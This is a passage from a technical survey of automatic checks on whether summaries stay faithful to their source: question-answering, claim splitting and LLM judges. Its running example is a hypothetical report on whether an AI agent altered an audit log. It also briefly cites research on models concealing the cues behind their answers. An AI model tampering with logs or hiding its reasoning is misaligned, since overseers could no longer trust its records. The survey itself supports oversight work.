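| Checker | Main change | CNN and Daily Mail | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | Questions from the summary, scored by F1 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| QAGS | Answers taken from both texts | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| QuestEval | Extra questions from the source | 0.51 | 0.23 |
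| QAFactEval | Learned comparison of answers, longer questions | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The last three rows use the same labelled summaries, but FEQA's figures come from a different set. Fabbri and colleagues tested QAFactEval on SummaC's six collections, one of which they had relabelled. It scored 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best entailment model they tried. *TRUE* later found that question-based and entailment methods performed about equally well.

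The older checkers are still in use. *QFS-Composer* (2026), which presents a summarisation system for less-resourced languages, relies on QAGS and QuestEval. Other researchers use general language models to write and answer the questions. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Examination Framework*, used DeepSeek-V3 on translations, news summaries and clinical notes. Both teams switched to yes/no questions.

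### How the audit-log summaries score

Suppose the answerer is careless. It looks for the passage most like the question and returns whatever phrase fits. These are some of the questions that a QAGS-style checker might ask about the three faulty summaries:

| Summary | Question | Expected answer | Careless answer from the source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Who found evidence that the agent had altered the audit log? | the reviewers | the reviewers | 1 |
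| A | What did the reviewers find? | evidence | no evidence | 0.67 |
| B | Who did not alter the audit log? | the agent | the agent | 1 |
| C | What was deliberate? | the gaps | the gaps | 1 |
| C | What were the gaps in? | the record | the audit log | 0.4 |

According to the source, nobody found evidence, so the first question has no right answer. But "the reviewers" is in the same position in sentence (1) and Summary A, so the reversal scores as perfect agreement. Questions about "the agent" and "the audit log" would also get perfect scores. The reversal changes only the answer to "What did the reviewers find?", and even that answer gets an F1 of 0.67 because the two short versions differ only by the word "no". Summary A averages 0.92 over the four questions.

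Summary B also gets full marks. Summary C loses marks for the harmless change from "audit log" to "record", but not for leaving out the contractor, which the checker should have penalised.

Wang, Cho and Lewis object that word-overlap scores barely change when "not" is added to "I am writing my paper in Vancouver". Their own question-based method can also miss the change, because an answerer that overlooks the "not" will answer "Where am I writing my paper?" with "Vancouver" for either version.

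### The presupposition problem

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. "Who found evidence?" presupposes that somebody did. A question about a noun phrase tests only that phrase and presupposes the rest of the statement. This works well when the error is in the noun phrase. For instance, QAGS caught a summary that named an attacker as Faisal Khan instead of Usman Khan. But polarity and certainty mostly depend on words like "not", "may" and "rejected", which are never the expected answer. If a summary omits who made a claim, it has no phrase naming the speaker to ask about. In the collections that Kamoi and colleagues studied, about 26% of the wrong words were outside noun phrases and names.

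How much this matters depends on how often answerers accept a false presupposition. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests that took the claim for granted to varying degrees. Models that reasoned before answering still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. However, they had no source document, and some requests demanded an article supporting the claim. An answerer that has the audit-log report has an easier task, so these figures are evidence that models tend to go along with the question, but they are not an error rate for checkers.

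### Letting the answerer decline

The obvious remedy is to let the answerer reply "unanswerable" and score that reply as 0. A careful answerer would then reject "Who found evidence that the agent had altered the audit log?", "Who did not alter the audit log?" and "What was deliberate?" Fabbri and colleagues found that balanced accuracy fell from 77.5% to 72.1% when the checker dropped this rule and used the answerer's best guess for every question. They explain that a forced guess often matches by accident because the same phrase can occur in both texts in different contexts.

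The answerer has to learn when to decline to answer. Scialom and colleagues added questions paired at random with unrelated paragraphs to existing training data, arguing that the unanswerable questions that come up in checking are not usually designed to mislead. That seems right for invented details, but a question made from Summary A shares nearly every word with sentence (1). It is as misleading as a question written to trick the model, and training on unrelated paragraphs probably won't help with it.

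An answerer that marks too many questions unanswerable causes false alarms. In one of Fabbri and colleagues' examples, a summary correctly reported that a band would perform two shows, but the answerer marked "Who will perform two shows?" unanswerable, and the score fell from 0.80 to 0. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found a similar trade-off on four benchmarks, where methods that made models better at rejecting false presuppositions consistently made them worse at questions whose presuppositions were true, mainly because the models rejected whatever they could not verify. Most summaries are faithful, so a checker with this problem would often raise false alarms. Some of the strictness is still useful to an overseer, because Summaries B and C are faulty for making claims that the source leaves unverified.

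### Yes/no questions

A yes/no question asks about the claim that the other kind takes for granted. Here are the answers a careful answerer should give:

| Question | From the summary | From the source |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reviewers find evidence that the agent had altered the audit log? | Yes (A) | No |
| Did the agent alter the audit log? | No (B) | Unknown |
| Were the gaps deliberate? | Yes (C) | Unknown |

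Gilhuly and Shahzad count it as an inconsistency when the source and the summary give opposite yes/no answers to a question, and as a hallucination when the summary answers "yes" or "no" but the source gives "unknown". Their scheme therefore separates the reversed finding in Summary A from the unsupported claims in B and C, which most of the entailment checkers above do not. The two methods are similar, since "yes", "no" and "unknown" correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutrality. A yes/no checker is therefore likely to have the same trouble as entailment models with hedges and reported speech. For example, it will pass Summary C if it treats the contractor's statement as fact.

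Models have trouble writing some yes/no questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to write only questions with the answer "yes", so Gilhuly and Shahzad had it write an answer key as it went along. Raha and colleagues chose to use only "yes" questions. When they checked these questions against the text they came from, 99.4% of 6,141 still got a "yes". When they also let the model write questions with the answer "I don't know", only 22.3% of 1,021 kept that answer. The "yes" questions are clearly better formed, but an answerer that tends to agree will give a bad summary a good score.

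The scoring can also lose a reversal that the questions have found. Raha and colleagues write ten questions from each text, put them to the other text, and calculate three main scores:

- Coverage is 100 minus the percentage of source questions that get "I don't know" from the summary.
- Conformity is 100 minus the percentage of source questions that get "no" from the summary.
- Consistency is 100 minus the percentage of summary questions that get "I don't know" from the source.

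None of these three scores counts a summary question whose answer is "no" according to the source, which is what happens with Summary A. Its consistency would be a perfect 100. Its conformity would fall only if one of the ten source questions happened to be about the reviewers' finding, which is far from certain with a long report. Counting the "no" answers would fix this. Until then, a user should read the mismatched questions and not rely on the scores.

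The mismatches themselves look useful. Raha and colleagues compared them with the errors that Pagnoni and colleagues had labelled in news summaries. The mismatches corresponded to 298 of the 449 errors. These included 35 of the 38 predicate errors, the class that contains reversals, and 28 of the 33 circumstance errors, the class that contains wrong modality. But both classes are small and contain other mistakes, and the figures measure sensitivity but not specificity.

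### Asking about certainty and speaker

Noun-phrase questions don't test how sure a claim is or who made it, so a checker could ask about these directly. In the audit-log report, the answer to "Who says that the gaps were deliberate?" is "one contractor". Summary C gives no answer, which shows that the attribution was lost. For Summary B, the checker could ask "Has anyone established that the agent left the log alone?" The summary implies that someone has, but the report describes only a search that found nothing.

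A program that writes questions from the phrases in Summary C has nothing to prompt a question about the speaker. One solution is to ask the same questions about every summary. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a model write six reusable questions for each aspect of faithfulness, all of which require comparing the summary with its source. A set for checking certainty and attribution might include "Does the summary state any claim more firmly than the source does?" and "Does the summary present anyone's opinion as fact?" These questions don't point to a particular sentence, so the model answering them has to find the problem itself. Anyone who adopts them should first test them on summaries with known certainty and attribution errors.

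### Questions written from the source

Questions written from the source don't repeat the summary's errors. Sentence (3) would naturally lead to "Who said the gaps were deliberate?" and sentence (2) to "How many sessions could not be recovered?" A reader can't answer the question about sessions from summary B or C, or the one about the speaker from C.

QuestEval asks such questions but makes little use of the answers. Its formula for this half of the score is

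recall = Σ *W*(*q*, *D*) × (1 − *P*(unanswerable | *S*, *q*)) ÷ Σ *W*(*q*, *D*)

where *S* is the summary, *W* is the weight of a question and the sums run over all questions from the source. Only whether the summary offers an answer counts. Asked "What did the reviewers find?", Summary A offers "evidence", so it earns full credit for the opposite of the right answer. Scialom and colleagues acknowledge that a summary could answer incorrectly. They chose this measure because F1 would punish correct answers in different words, such as "ACL" for "Association for Computational Linguistics".

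Source questions also penalise every omission, even though a summary has to omit most of its source. In Scialom and colleagues' tests, questions from the summary alone correlated at 0.47 with human ratings of consistency, and adding source questions lowered the correlation to 0.42. Fabbri and colleagues left source questions out of QAFactEval because they mix up faithfulness with the choice of what to include. A short list of source questions about the main finding, its limits and its speakers would probably be more useful to an overseer than questions about every noun in a long report.

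### Finding the error, not just the bad summary

Asking questions is attractive partly because the failed ones should show which part of the summary is wrong. Kamoi and colleagues tested this on summaries in which people had marked the words that were wrong. QuestEval and QAFactEval often identified unfaithful summaries well but located the errors in them poorly. A trivial program that flagged every content word missing from the source located errors better on every dataset.

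The cause is again the presupposition. In one example, a summary correctly says that someone collects matchbox labels but invents the detail that they have done so for 15 years. The question about the labels becomes "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" A good answerer replies "unanswerable", so the checker marks the labels as an error even though they are correct. The remedy for careless answerers therefore makes this problem worse. With Summary A, a careful answerer would reject the questions about the reviewers, the agent and the audit log, and the checker would flag all three, although the only error is a missing "no".

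Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths, but questions of any given length were no better at locating errors than QAFactEval's automatic questions. Long questions contained more errors copied from the summary, and short ones were ambiguous. For example, "Where was there heavy rain?" had one answer in the summary and several in the article. They concluded that designers should prefer entailment, because a question long enough to be clear contains nearly the whole sentence, so answering it indirectly tests whether the source entails that sentence.

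This criticism matters less to someone who only wants to know which summaries to reread. Questions pick up errors only from summaries that contain them, so the resulting false flags appear only in unfaithful summaries.

Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) present a method called QASemConsistency in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*. It breaks a summary into question-answer pairs that each express a single relation, with "someone" or "something" in place of the other details. An entailment model or a general language model then decides whether the source supports each pair, so the method doesn't need to compare answers. In their example, a man with measles has died of an unknown cause, but the summary mentions "a man who died of measles". The pair "Who died? A man" passes, while "How someone died? from measles" fails, which shows that the error is in the cause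 of death.

People who labelled such pairs in news summaries agreed well with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement). In an earlier study, people who highlighted wrong words had a kappa of 0.35. Scores based on the pair labels also predicted which of two summaries other people would find more faithful, with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.20 for the older question-answering approach. That comparison used only 37 pairs of summaries, and the older approach did slightly better on 16 pairs of biographies. The best automatic version, which used GPT-4o as the judge, had a balanced accuracy of 75.7% on the news summaries.

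QASemConsistency keeps negation inside the question, as in "What didn't establish something?" For Summary B, it would produce a pair like "Who didn't alter something? The agent", and for Summary C, "What was deliberate? The gaps". Whether it flags these pairs depends on the model that judges whether the source supports them. Like most of the entailment checkers, it gives the same label to contradicted pairs and unsupported ones.

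## Splitting a summary into claims and checking each one

QASemConsistency splits a summary into questions and answers before checking it. A larger group of checkers splits it into short statements, called claims. Checking each claim separately shows the reader which one failed. But a language model usually does the splitting, and it can drop a "not", a "may" or the attribution to a speaker, just as the summariser can.

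### The three steps

Suppose a summary reads "The agent came under suspicion. The reviewers found no evidence against it, and two sessions are missing." A checker would handle the last sentence as follows:

1. Split it into "The reviewers found no evidence against it" and "Two sessions are missing".
2. Make each claim understandable alone, which here means replacing "it" with "the agent". Researchers call this decontextualisation.
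3. Verify each claim against the source, using an entailment model or a general language model.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the score on which most later methods build. For a text *y* that splits into a set of claims *A*, and a knowledge source *C*, it is

*f*(*y*) = (number of claims in *A* that *C* supports) ÷ (number of claims in *A*)

They applied it to biographies written by language models, with Wikipedia as the knowledge source. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Its sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, which a single verdict per sentence would have hidden. The team also examined 30 unsupported claims by the search assistant PerplexityAI. Five were attribution shifts, in which the assistant repeated someone else's subjective statement as its own, such as a journalist's praise of the actor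 Chadwick Boseman.

The formula gives every claim equal weight and assumes that the source never contradicts itself. Biographies and Wikipedia roughly fit those assumptions, but inspection reports often don't, because the main finding matters more than the dates, and witnesses may disagree.

### What later splitters changed

FActScore's splitter left pronouns unresolved, as in "His notable film credits include The Game", and SAFE, a successor, extracted claims as trivial as "3.2 is a number". *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details that identify it, such as time and place. To resolve pronouns, the splitter also reads up to three sentences before the current one and one after it. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. *Only Say What You Know* still used VeriScore as its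 main measure in 2026, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a method that adds a test for ambiguity. In one example, a sentence says that John stressed how much executives had supported him, then adds "highlighting the importance of mentorship". Either John highlighted mentorship or the writer did. If the context doesn't show which, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence. Its prompt also requires claims to keep the name of whoever said or did something.

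Extracting only verifiable claims makes sense when the checker has to search the web for evidence, but it risks missing distorted meaning. Claimify's prompt excludes "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as unverifiable, along with sentences about a lack of information. Claimify might therefore extract nothing from "Tampering may have gone unseen", and perhaps nothing from "The reviewers found no evidence". To check a summary, the checker only has to find out whether the source makes the same claim with the same doubt, not whether tampering went unseen.

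Newer splitters differ on which statements count as claims. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, keeps qualifiers and source attributions but leaves out predictions and opinions. *VeriFact* (2025), which checks clinical text against patient records, is the better model for summaries because it treats hypotheses as claims to be extracted with their full context.

Splitters also differ in how small they make each claim. *MedSNIP* (2026) normally keeps each sentence of a clinical case as one claim, to keep a chain of causes together. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores a core statement as subject, relation and object, and attaches details such as dates, conditions and exceptions as separate qualifiers. For example, "France has a population of 64.5 million" carries the qualifiers "2026" and "excluding overseas departments". A verifier can then reject the year without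 rejecting the population.

### How the splitter changes the score

Suppose a summary says "Two sessions could not be recovered, and the reviewers found evidence that the agent had altered the audit log." The second half reverses what the source says. A splitter that cuts at "and" produces two claims. One is supported, so the score is 0.5. Another splitter might add "There were sessions", "There were reviewers", "There was an agent" and "There was an audit log". Five of six claims are now supported, and the same summary scores 0.83.

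Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) found this effect in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* when they ran several splitters on the same biographies, and the FActScore changed with the splitter. The average number of claims that matched the original sentences ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography. They prefer the splitter with the most such claims, since small claims help to locate an error. But small claims can also dilute an error, as in the example above, and so can repeated claims. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), FActScore's splitter scored near zero for uniqueness because its claims overlapped for almost every sentence the annotators examined.

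A splitter can also leave out details, so the verifier never checks them for errors. Metropolitansky and Larson tested several splitters on answers from Microsoft Copilot. VeriScore's claims covered 56.1% of the verifiable details, compared with 87.6% for Claimify's.

Claims can also be too small to keep their context. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John Smith expresses support for government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim, "John Smith supports government regulations", sounds complete, but a checker might reject it after finding that he opposes regulation of healthcare. To measure the effect of missing context, they wrote a fuller version of each claim and checked both versions with Google Search. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the splitter. Some differences arose because the two versions led to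 different web pages, which can't happen when a summary is checked against a fixed source.

Most extracted claims match their sentences, with rates of 99.0% for Claimify, 99.2% for VeriScore and 89.1% for a splitter called DnD. In a manual check of 410 claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one factual error and 13 claims that needed outside context. But many of these tests used biographies, which contain few hedges or disputed statements. When Liu and colleagues moved from biographies to more abstract text, the accuracy of a splitter that allows no qualifiers fell from 99.5% to 92.9%, while TriQua's fell only from 99.6% to 98.5%. None of these studies gives a separate error rate for sentences with a hedge, a speaker or a negation.

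### How splitting creates and erases errors

A faithful summary might include the sentence "One contractor said the gaps were deliberate." If the splitter reduces this to "The gaps were deliberate", it creates an attribution error before any check takes place. The verifier then correctly rejects the claim, but the evaluation counts the error against the summariser.

The same can happen with hedges, conditions and the scope of a negation. For the example with a condition, suppose the audit-log report continues: "The agent is suspended. It can return to service if the missing sessions are found." Each sentence in the middle column below is faithful, but the claim made from it fails.

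| Wording at risk | Faithful summary | Claim after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | One contractor said the gaps were deliberate. | The gaps were deliberate. |
| Hedge | Tampering may have gone unseen. | Tampering went unseen. |
| Condition | The agent can return to service if the sessions are found. | The agent can return to service. |
| Scope of "no" | No more than seven sessions were recovered. | No sessions were recovered. |

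Splitting can equally erase an error. In the next table, every summary is faulty but passes.

| Wording at risk | Faulty summary | Claim after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | One contractor spoke to the reviewers. The gaps were deliberate. | According to one contractor, the gaps were deliberate. |
| Hedge | Tampering is unlikely to have gone unseen. | No claim, because the splitter skips speculation |
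| Condition | The agent is suspended if the contractor is right. | The agent is suspended. |
| Scope of "no" | No sessions were recovered. | Some sessions were not recovered. |

Splitting can also erase an error, which is more dangerous than a false alarm because a false alarm at least makes somebody look at the source. This happens in the second step of the speaker example, where the model adds context from a neighbouring sentence and corrects the mistake that the check was meant to find. Liu and colleagues noticed that VeriScore sometimes adds context that the original text doesn't support. A splitter may also correct a claim it treats as false, as summarisers did in FaithConflict. *MedSNIP* guards against this by telling its splitter to preserve the stance of the text and not to correct claims that look wrong.

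Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support. This would remove all four bad claims in the first table, as well as the speaker and condition examples in the second. It would not remove "Some sessions were not recovered", which follows from the faulty sentence, or restore a claim that the splitter skipped. *DecMetrics* (2025) tests for both problems by checking whether the claims taken together entail the original sentence. "Some sessions were not recovered" does not entail "No sessions were recovered", so that split fails the test. A checker could run both tests and send the verifier the whole sentence if its split fails either one.

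### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Some studies have found that splitting claims improves accuracy and others that it reduces it, a disagreement Hu, Long and Wang (2024) set out to explain in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. In *MiniCheck*, splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, while costing two to four times as much. Liu and colleagues tested short claims with the evidence supplied and got the best overall F1 score, 86.2, by checking each claim whole, compared with 85.9 when splitting with TriQua and 83.6 with VeriScore. With a smaller model, TriQua scored about four points lower than checking claims whole, mainly because rejecting one part was enough to reject a correct claim.

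*CREDENCE* (2026) reports gains on five benchmarks, from 0.2 percentage points on claims that were already simple to 25.8 on complex scientific ones. In one case, the verdict depended on the direction of an effect in nerve cells, and the checker got it right only when the direction was a separate claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved F1 by about six points on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when the same evidence was repeated for every part.

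The results support checking short summary sentences whole and splitting those that are long or contain many claims. Each claim should then go to the verifier with the relevant source passages. A fixed rule for how finely to split is unlikely to suit both kinds of sentence. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also identifies this weakness in existing splitters.

### Averages and worst claims

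Suppose a summary contains ten claims. Nine correctly report dates, names and procedures, and the tenth is Summary A, which reverses the main finding. The full summary's FActScore is 0.9, the same as for a summary with nine correct claims and one wrong date.

VeriScore can make the reversed summary look better still. It combines precision, *P*, with a measure of whether the text contains enough supported claims:

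*R* = min(*S* ÷ *K*, 1), and *F*₁ = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

Here *S* is the number of supported claims, and *K* is the median number of claims in texts of the same kind. If *K* is 8, the summary has *P* = 0.9 and *R* = 1, so it scores 0.95. Like most of the entailment checkers, VeriScore gives contradicted and inconclusive claims the same label. VeriScore does this because people had marked only nine of 320 claims as contradicted.

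The alternative is to score a summary by its worst claim. If a supported claim counts as 1 and an unsupported one as 0, this summary scores 0, and the checker flags it. But under this rule, a single mistake by the verifier can flag a faithful summary. If a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, a faithful summary with ten claims has a 26% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.97¹⁰). With 30 claims, the chance is 60%.

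An overseer needs to see which claims failed, with contradictions listed first and the source sentence beside each. It takes only a few seconds to read "Nine of ten supported; one contradicted: 'The reviewers found evidence that the agent had altered the audit log.'" The average score is still useful for comparing summarisers across many documents, as long as the splitter stays the same.

### Why checking the summary's claims misses omissions

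Suppose a policy states "The agent is allowed to delete logs older than 30 days. Logs from sessions under review are exempt." The summary repeats the first sentence and omits the second. Its only claim matches the source word for word, so a verifier will probably pass it. The verifier checks only claims that appear in the summary, so it doesn't detect the missing exemption. An official relying on the summary might then let the agent delete evidence in a case they are investigating.

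A support score does not measure what a summary leaves out, so a summary can score perfectly and still be incomplete. *A Hybrid Hierarchical 1D-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Extractive Summarization* (2026) describes a system that summarises clinical records by copying their sentences, which gave it a support score of 1.0. But its summaries covered only 20.5% of the findings in chest X-ray reports and 14.6% in records of hospital stays. These coverage figures come from rough automatic measures, and any summary has to leave out most of its source.

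### Checking from the source

A reverse check starts from the source and looks for the words that limit its meaning:

1. List every negation, hedge, condition, exception and speaker in the source, together with the statement it applies to.
2. Look for each statement in the summary.
3. Label the limiting words "kept" if they survive with the statement, "changed" if the statement appears without them or with different ones, and "left out" if the statement is missing too.

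Here are the results for the three faulty summaries of the audit-log report:

| In the source | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: "no evidence" | Changed | Changed | Left out |
| Hedge: "may have gone unseen" | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Speaker: "one contractor said" | Left out | Left out | Changed |

Every case marked "changed" is worth reviewing. Cases marked "left out" are often harmless, so the checker should rank them by whether the summary includes a statement that the missing words limit. In the policy example, the exemption limits the rule about old logs, and the summary states that rule. In Summary B, the two lost sessions limit the finding about the agent. The checker should therefore link each exception to the statement it limits, even if they are pages apart.

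Kwon used word lists to run a simple version of this check on agents' notes, but the lists missed many attributions and hedges. A language model would probably find more, although its list may vary. In *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026), a judge lists the important facts in a source and marks each as covered or missing. It makes a new list on every call, so two summaries of the same source may be measured against different facts. Saving one list per source and having a person correct it would make those summaries comparable.

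*Information Satisfaction* (2026) bases the list on a particular reader's role and what they need to know. It counts an item as covered if the summary addresses the same information. Summary A addresses what the reviewers found, so it could pass while saying the opposite. *LongSumEval* (2026) measures coverage by asking questions based on the source and letting the model reply "unanswerable" if the summary contains no answer. As with QuestEval, the answers must also be compared to catch a reversal.

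### Measuring coverage by changing the source

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, measure omission using a language model's probabilities rather than its written judgment. They change one fact in the source and calculate how much less probable the summary becomes. If "two of nine sessions" becomes "four of nine sessions", the probability of a summary that mentions two missing sessions should fall, while that of a summary that never mentions the number should hardly change.

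For a summary *S* of *T* tokens, the original source *X* and the changed source *X*′, the calculation is

ℓ(*S* | *X*) = (1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token *t* | *X* and the earlier tokens of *S*)

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

A small Δ suggests that the summary omits the fact. The method averages Δ over up to three replacements.

The team tested it on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary contained a chosen fact and the other left it out or made it vaguer. Across four models, the method ranked an incomplete summary as more likely to omit the fact than a complete one in 76% to 83% of comparisons. The rate was 64% for the best method that only compared texts, and guessing would give 50%. With one replacement per fact, the rate was 89% for the 20 quantities and 77% for the 24 qualifications, the category closest to hedges and conditions.

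Much of this signal depends on wording. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of harmless rewording in the source, the rates fell to between 59% and 62%. In one case, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the ranking. An abstractive summary might therefore appear to have dropped a qualification that it only reworded. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities and someone to choose the facts to test. For now, it is better suited to adding evidence about a few critical qualifications than to replacing the reverse check.

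### A record for each claim

Both directions of checking would be easier if a program stored each claim from the source and the summary in the same form. A record could have five fields: the statement in its full wording, its polarity, its certainty, its speaker and any condition or limit. This table compares such records for the audit-log report:

| Field | Source (1) | Summary A | Summary B | Source (3) | Summary C |
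|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Reviewers found no evidence that the agent had altered the log | Reviewers found evidence that the agent had altered the log | The agent did not alter the log | One contractor said the gaps were deliberate | The gaps were deliberate |
| Polarity | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| Certainty | Open | Probable | Certain | Certain | Certain |
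| Speaker | Reviewers | Reviewers | None | One contractor | None |
| Condition or limit | Two of nine sessions missing | None | None | None | None |

The mismatches show what kind of error each summary contains. Summary A changes the polarity, Summary B changes the certainty and the speaker, and Summary C changes only the speaker. Source sentence (2) limits sentence (1), so the program has to read beyond the sentence it is recording.

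The best evidence for such a record comes from TriQua. Its scores for biographies correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91, and they were closer to the human scores than VeriScore's with all five language models tested. Scoring each core statement and its qualifiers as a single unit was less accurate, so checking the parts separately helps. Two language-model judges found harmful uses of qualifiers in only 1.1% to 2.2% of cases. *AtomEval* (2026) uses a similar record of subject, relation, object and "truth-critical modifiers" to test whether a reworded claim keeps its meaning. It applies a worst-claim rule, failing any rewording that loses one of the original propositions.

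TriQua also gives a reason to keep negation in the statement. If the negation were in a separate field, any later step that ignored that field would get the opposite of the source's meaning. TriQua's prompt therefore keeps "not" and "may" inside the relation and forbids recording a positive statement with the negation as a qualifier. It also makes the speaker the subject of a reported claim. The record above keeps the polarity, certainty and speaker in the statement and repeats them in separate fields. If the statement and a field disagree, the program can detect that one of them is wrong.

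No study here has tested whether all five fields together catch more reversals than checking whole sentences. Liu and colleagues worked mainly with biographies, and their splitter excludes predictions and unattributed opinions, which a record for official summaries would have to keep. Their whole-claim check also did best on short claims, so the program should verify each original sentence as well. It should use the record to explain a failure or find one that the verifier missed.

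## Using a language model as the judge

A language model can judge summaries without special training. Its user can change what it checks for by editing its instructions, for example by adding that a missing "may" counts as an error. The main risk is that the judge may accept mistakes made by the model that wrote the summary, because the two models have usually learned much the same things.

### Four designs

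The simplest judge gives a single verdict, such as "faithful" or "unfaithful". A common variation asks for a written explanation first, so that the model compares the texts before giving a verdict. *Play Favorites* (2025), for instance, asks for the reasoning and then one of five answers, from "none is faithful" to "all is faithful". The explanation can point an overseer to the right passage, but it may not show how the model reached its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews experiments in which models relied on hidden cues to answer a question but did not mention them in their reasoning.

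A checklist breaks the verdict into narrower questions. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, the judge scores a summary from 1 to 10 on each of 30 questions. A small neural network, trained on human-labeled English examples, then turns the scores into a verdict. Other checklist methods use yes/no answers.

In a debate, several copies of a model argue about the summary. Koupaee and colleagues use four copies and tell two that the summary is faithful and two that it is unfaithful, regardless of what each would have concluded alone. The copies argue for up to three rounds, and each can change its verdict after reading the others' arguments. If they still disagree, further copies read the arguments and vote.

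The table shows the balanced accuracy of these designs as percentages. The Llama column covers meeting summaries. The other two columns are averages for news summaries in eight languages, and their debate figures come from a different debate system.

| Design | Llama 3 70B | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 68.2 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Explanation first | 68.5 | 70.2 | 74.3 |
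| Debate, no assigned positions | 69.1 | 64.4 | 66.1 |
| Debate, assigned positions | 75.1 | – | – |
| 30-question checklist | – | 74.9 | 74.8 |

Asking the model for an explanation made almost no difference to accuracy. Debate helped noticeably only when the program assigned opposing positions. This beat a single verdict by 7 to 10 points on all four of Koupaee and colleagues' datasets. They observed that when a model is told a summary is unfaithful, it can often find a real error it would otherwise have missed. It also reports errors that aren't there, so false alarms rose.

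The checklist added nearly five points for Qwen3 but almost nothing for gpt-oss-120b, which was already more accurate than Qwen3 when each gave a single verdict. With a stronger judge, the main reason to use a checklist is to show what kind of error the summary contains.

### A checklist for polarity, certainty and speaker

About a third of the 30 questions concern certainty, and five concern attribution. Only one directly covers events that the summary reports but that, according to the source, did not happen. Nearly all the certainty questions are about overstatement, so a judge could easily pass a summary that says "may have altered the log" when the source says "altered the log".

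A shorter list for official summaries might have four questions. These are the answers a good judge should give for the audit-log report:

| Question | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the summary affirm something the source denies, or deny something it affirms? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it state any claim more firmly than the source does? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it state any claim less firmly than the source does? | No | No | No |
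| Does it leave out or change who made a claim? | No | Yes | Yes |

Every "yes" here means a fault. In the 30-question list, "yes" means a fault for four of the six questions on factual accuracy but a good summary for the other two, which makes mistakes more likely when a program averages the scores.

The judge should also quote the words on which it bases each "yes". Summaries B and C get the same four answers, but the quotations would show that "found no evidence" needs to be restored in B and the contractor in C. Quoting may also make the judge more careful. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint, which cut false complaints by about a seventh.

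### What the judge needs to see

Some judges in everyday use are given only the user's request and the model's answer, without the source. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact and found a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

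In one example of a reversal, a user asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge found nothing wrong with this careful-sounding answer in three runs without the passages, but flagged the error when it was given them.

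Adding a correct reference summary can make a judge worse. For news summaries, seeing the article raised the judge's precision (the share of its complaints that are correct), but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

However, a judge may not need the whole source. Given only the most relevant 11% of it, the judge found 98% as many errors as with the full text. Checking long reports this way would take much less computation but, as with retrieval for entailment models, the sentence needed to detect an error could be in the 89% left out.

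### Results on real model errors

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a deliberately difficult benchmark of summaries by ten language models, built from the passages on which automatic checkers disagreed most. Annotators labelled each fault "unwanted", "benign" (missing from the passage but true and acceptable to a reader) or "questionable". The best judge tested, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of only 57.7%.

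Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, repeated the test with newer judges and left out the benign and questionable cases. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 68.8% when given only the article and the summary, and 84.0% when also given nine other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors. That method suits a fixed set of test articles, but a new inspection report will not have nine annotated summaries.

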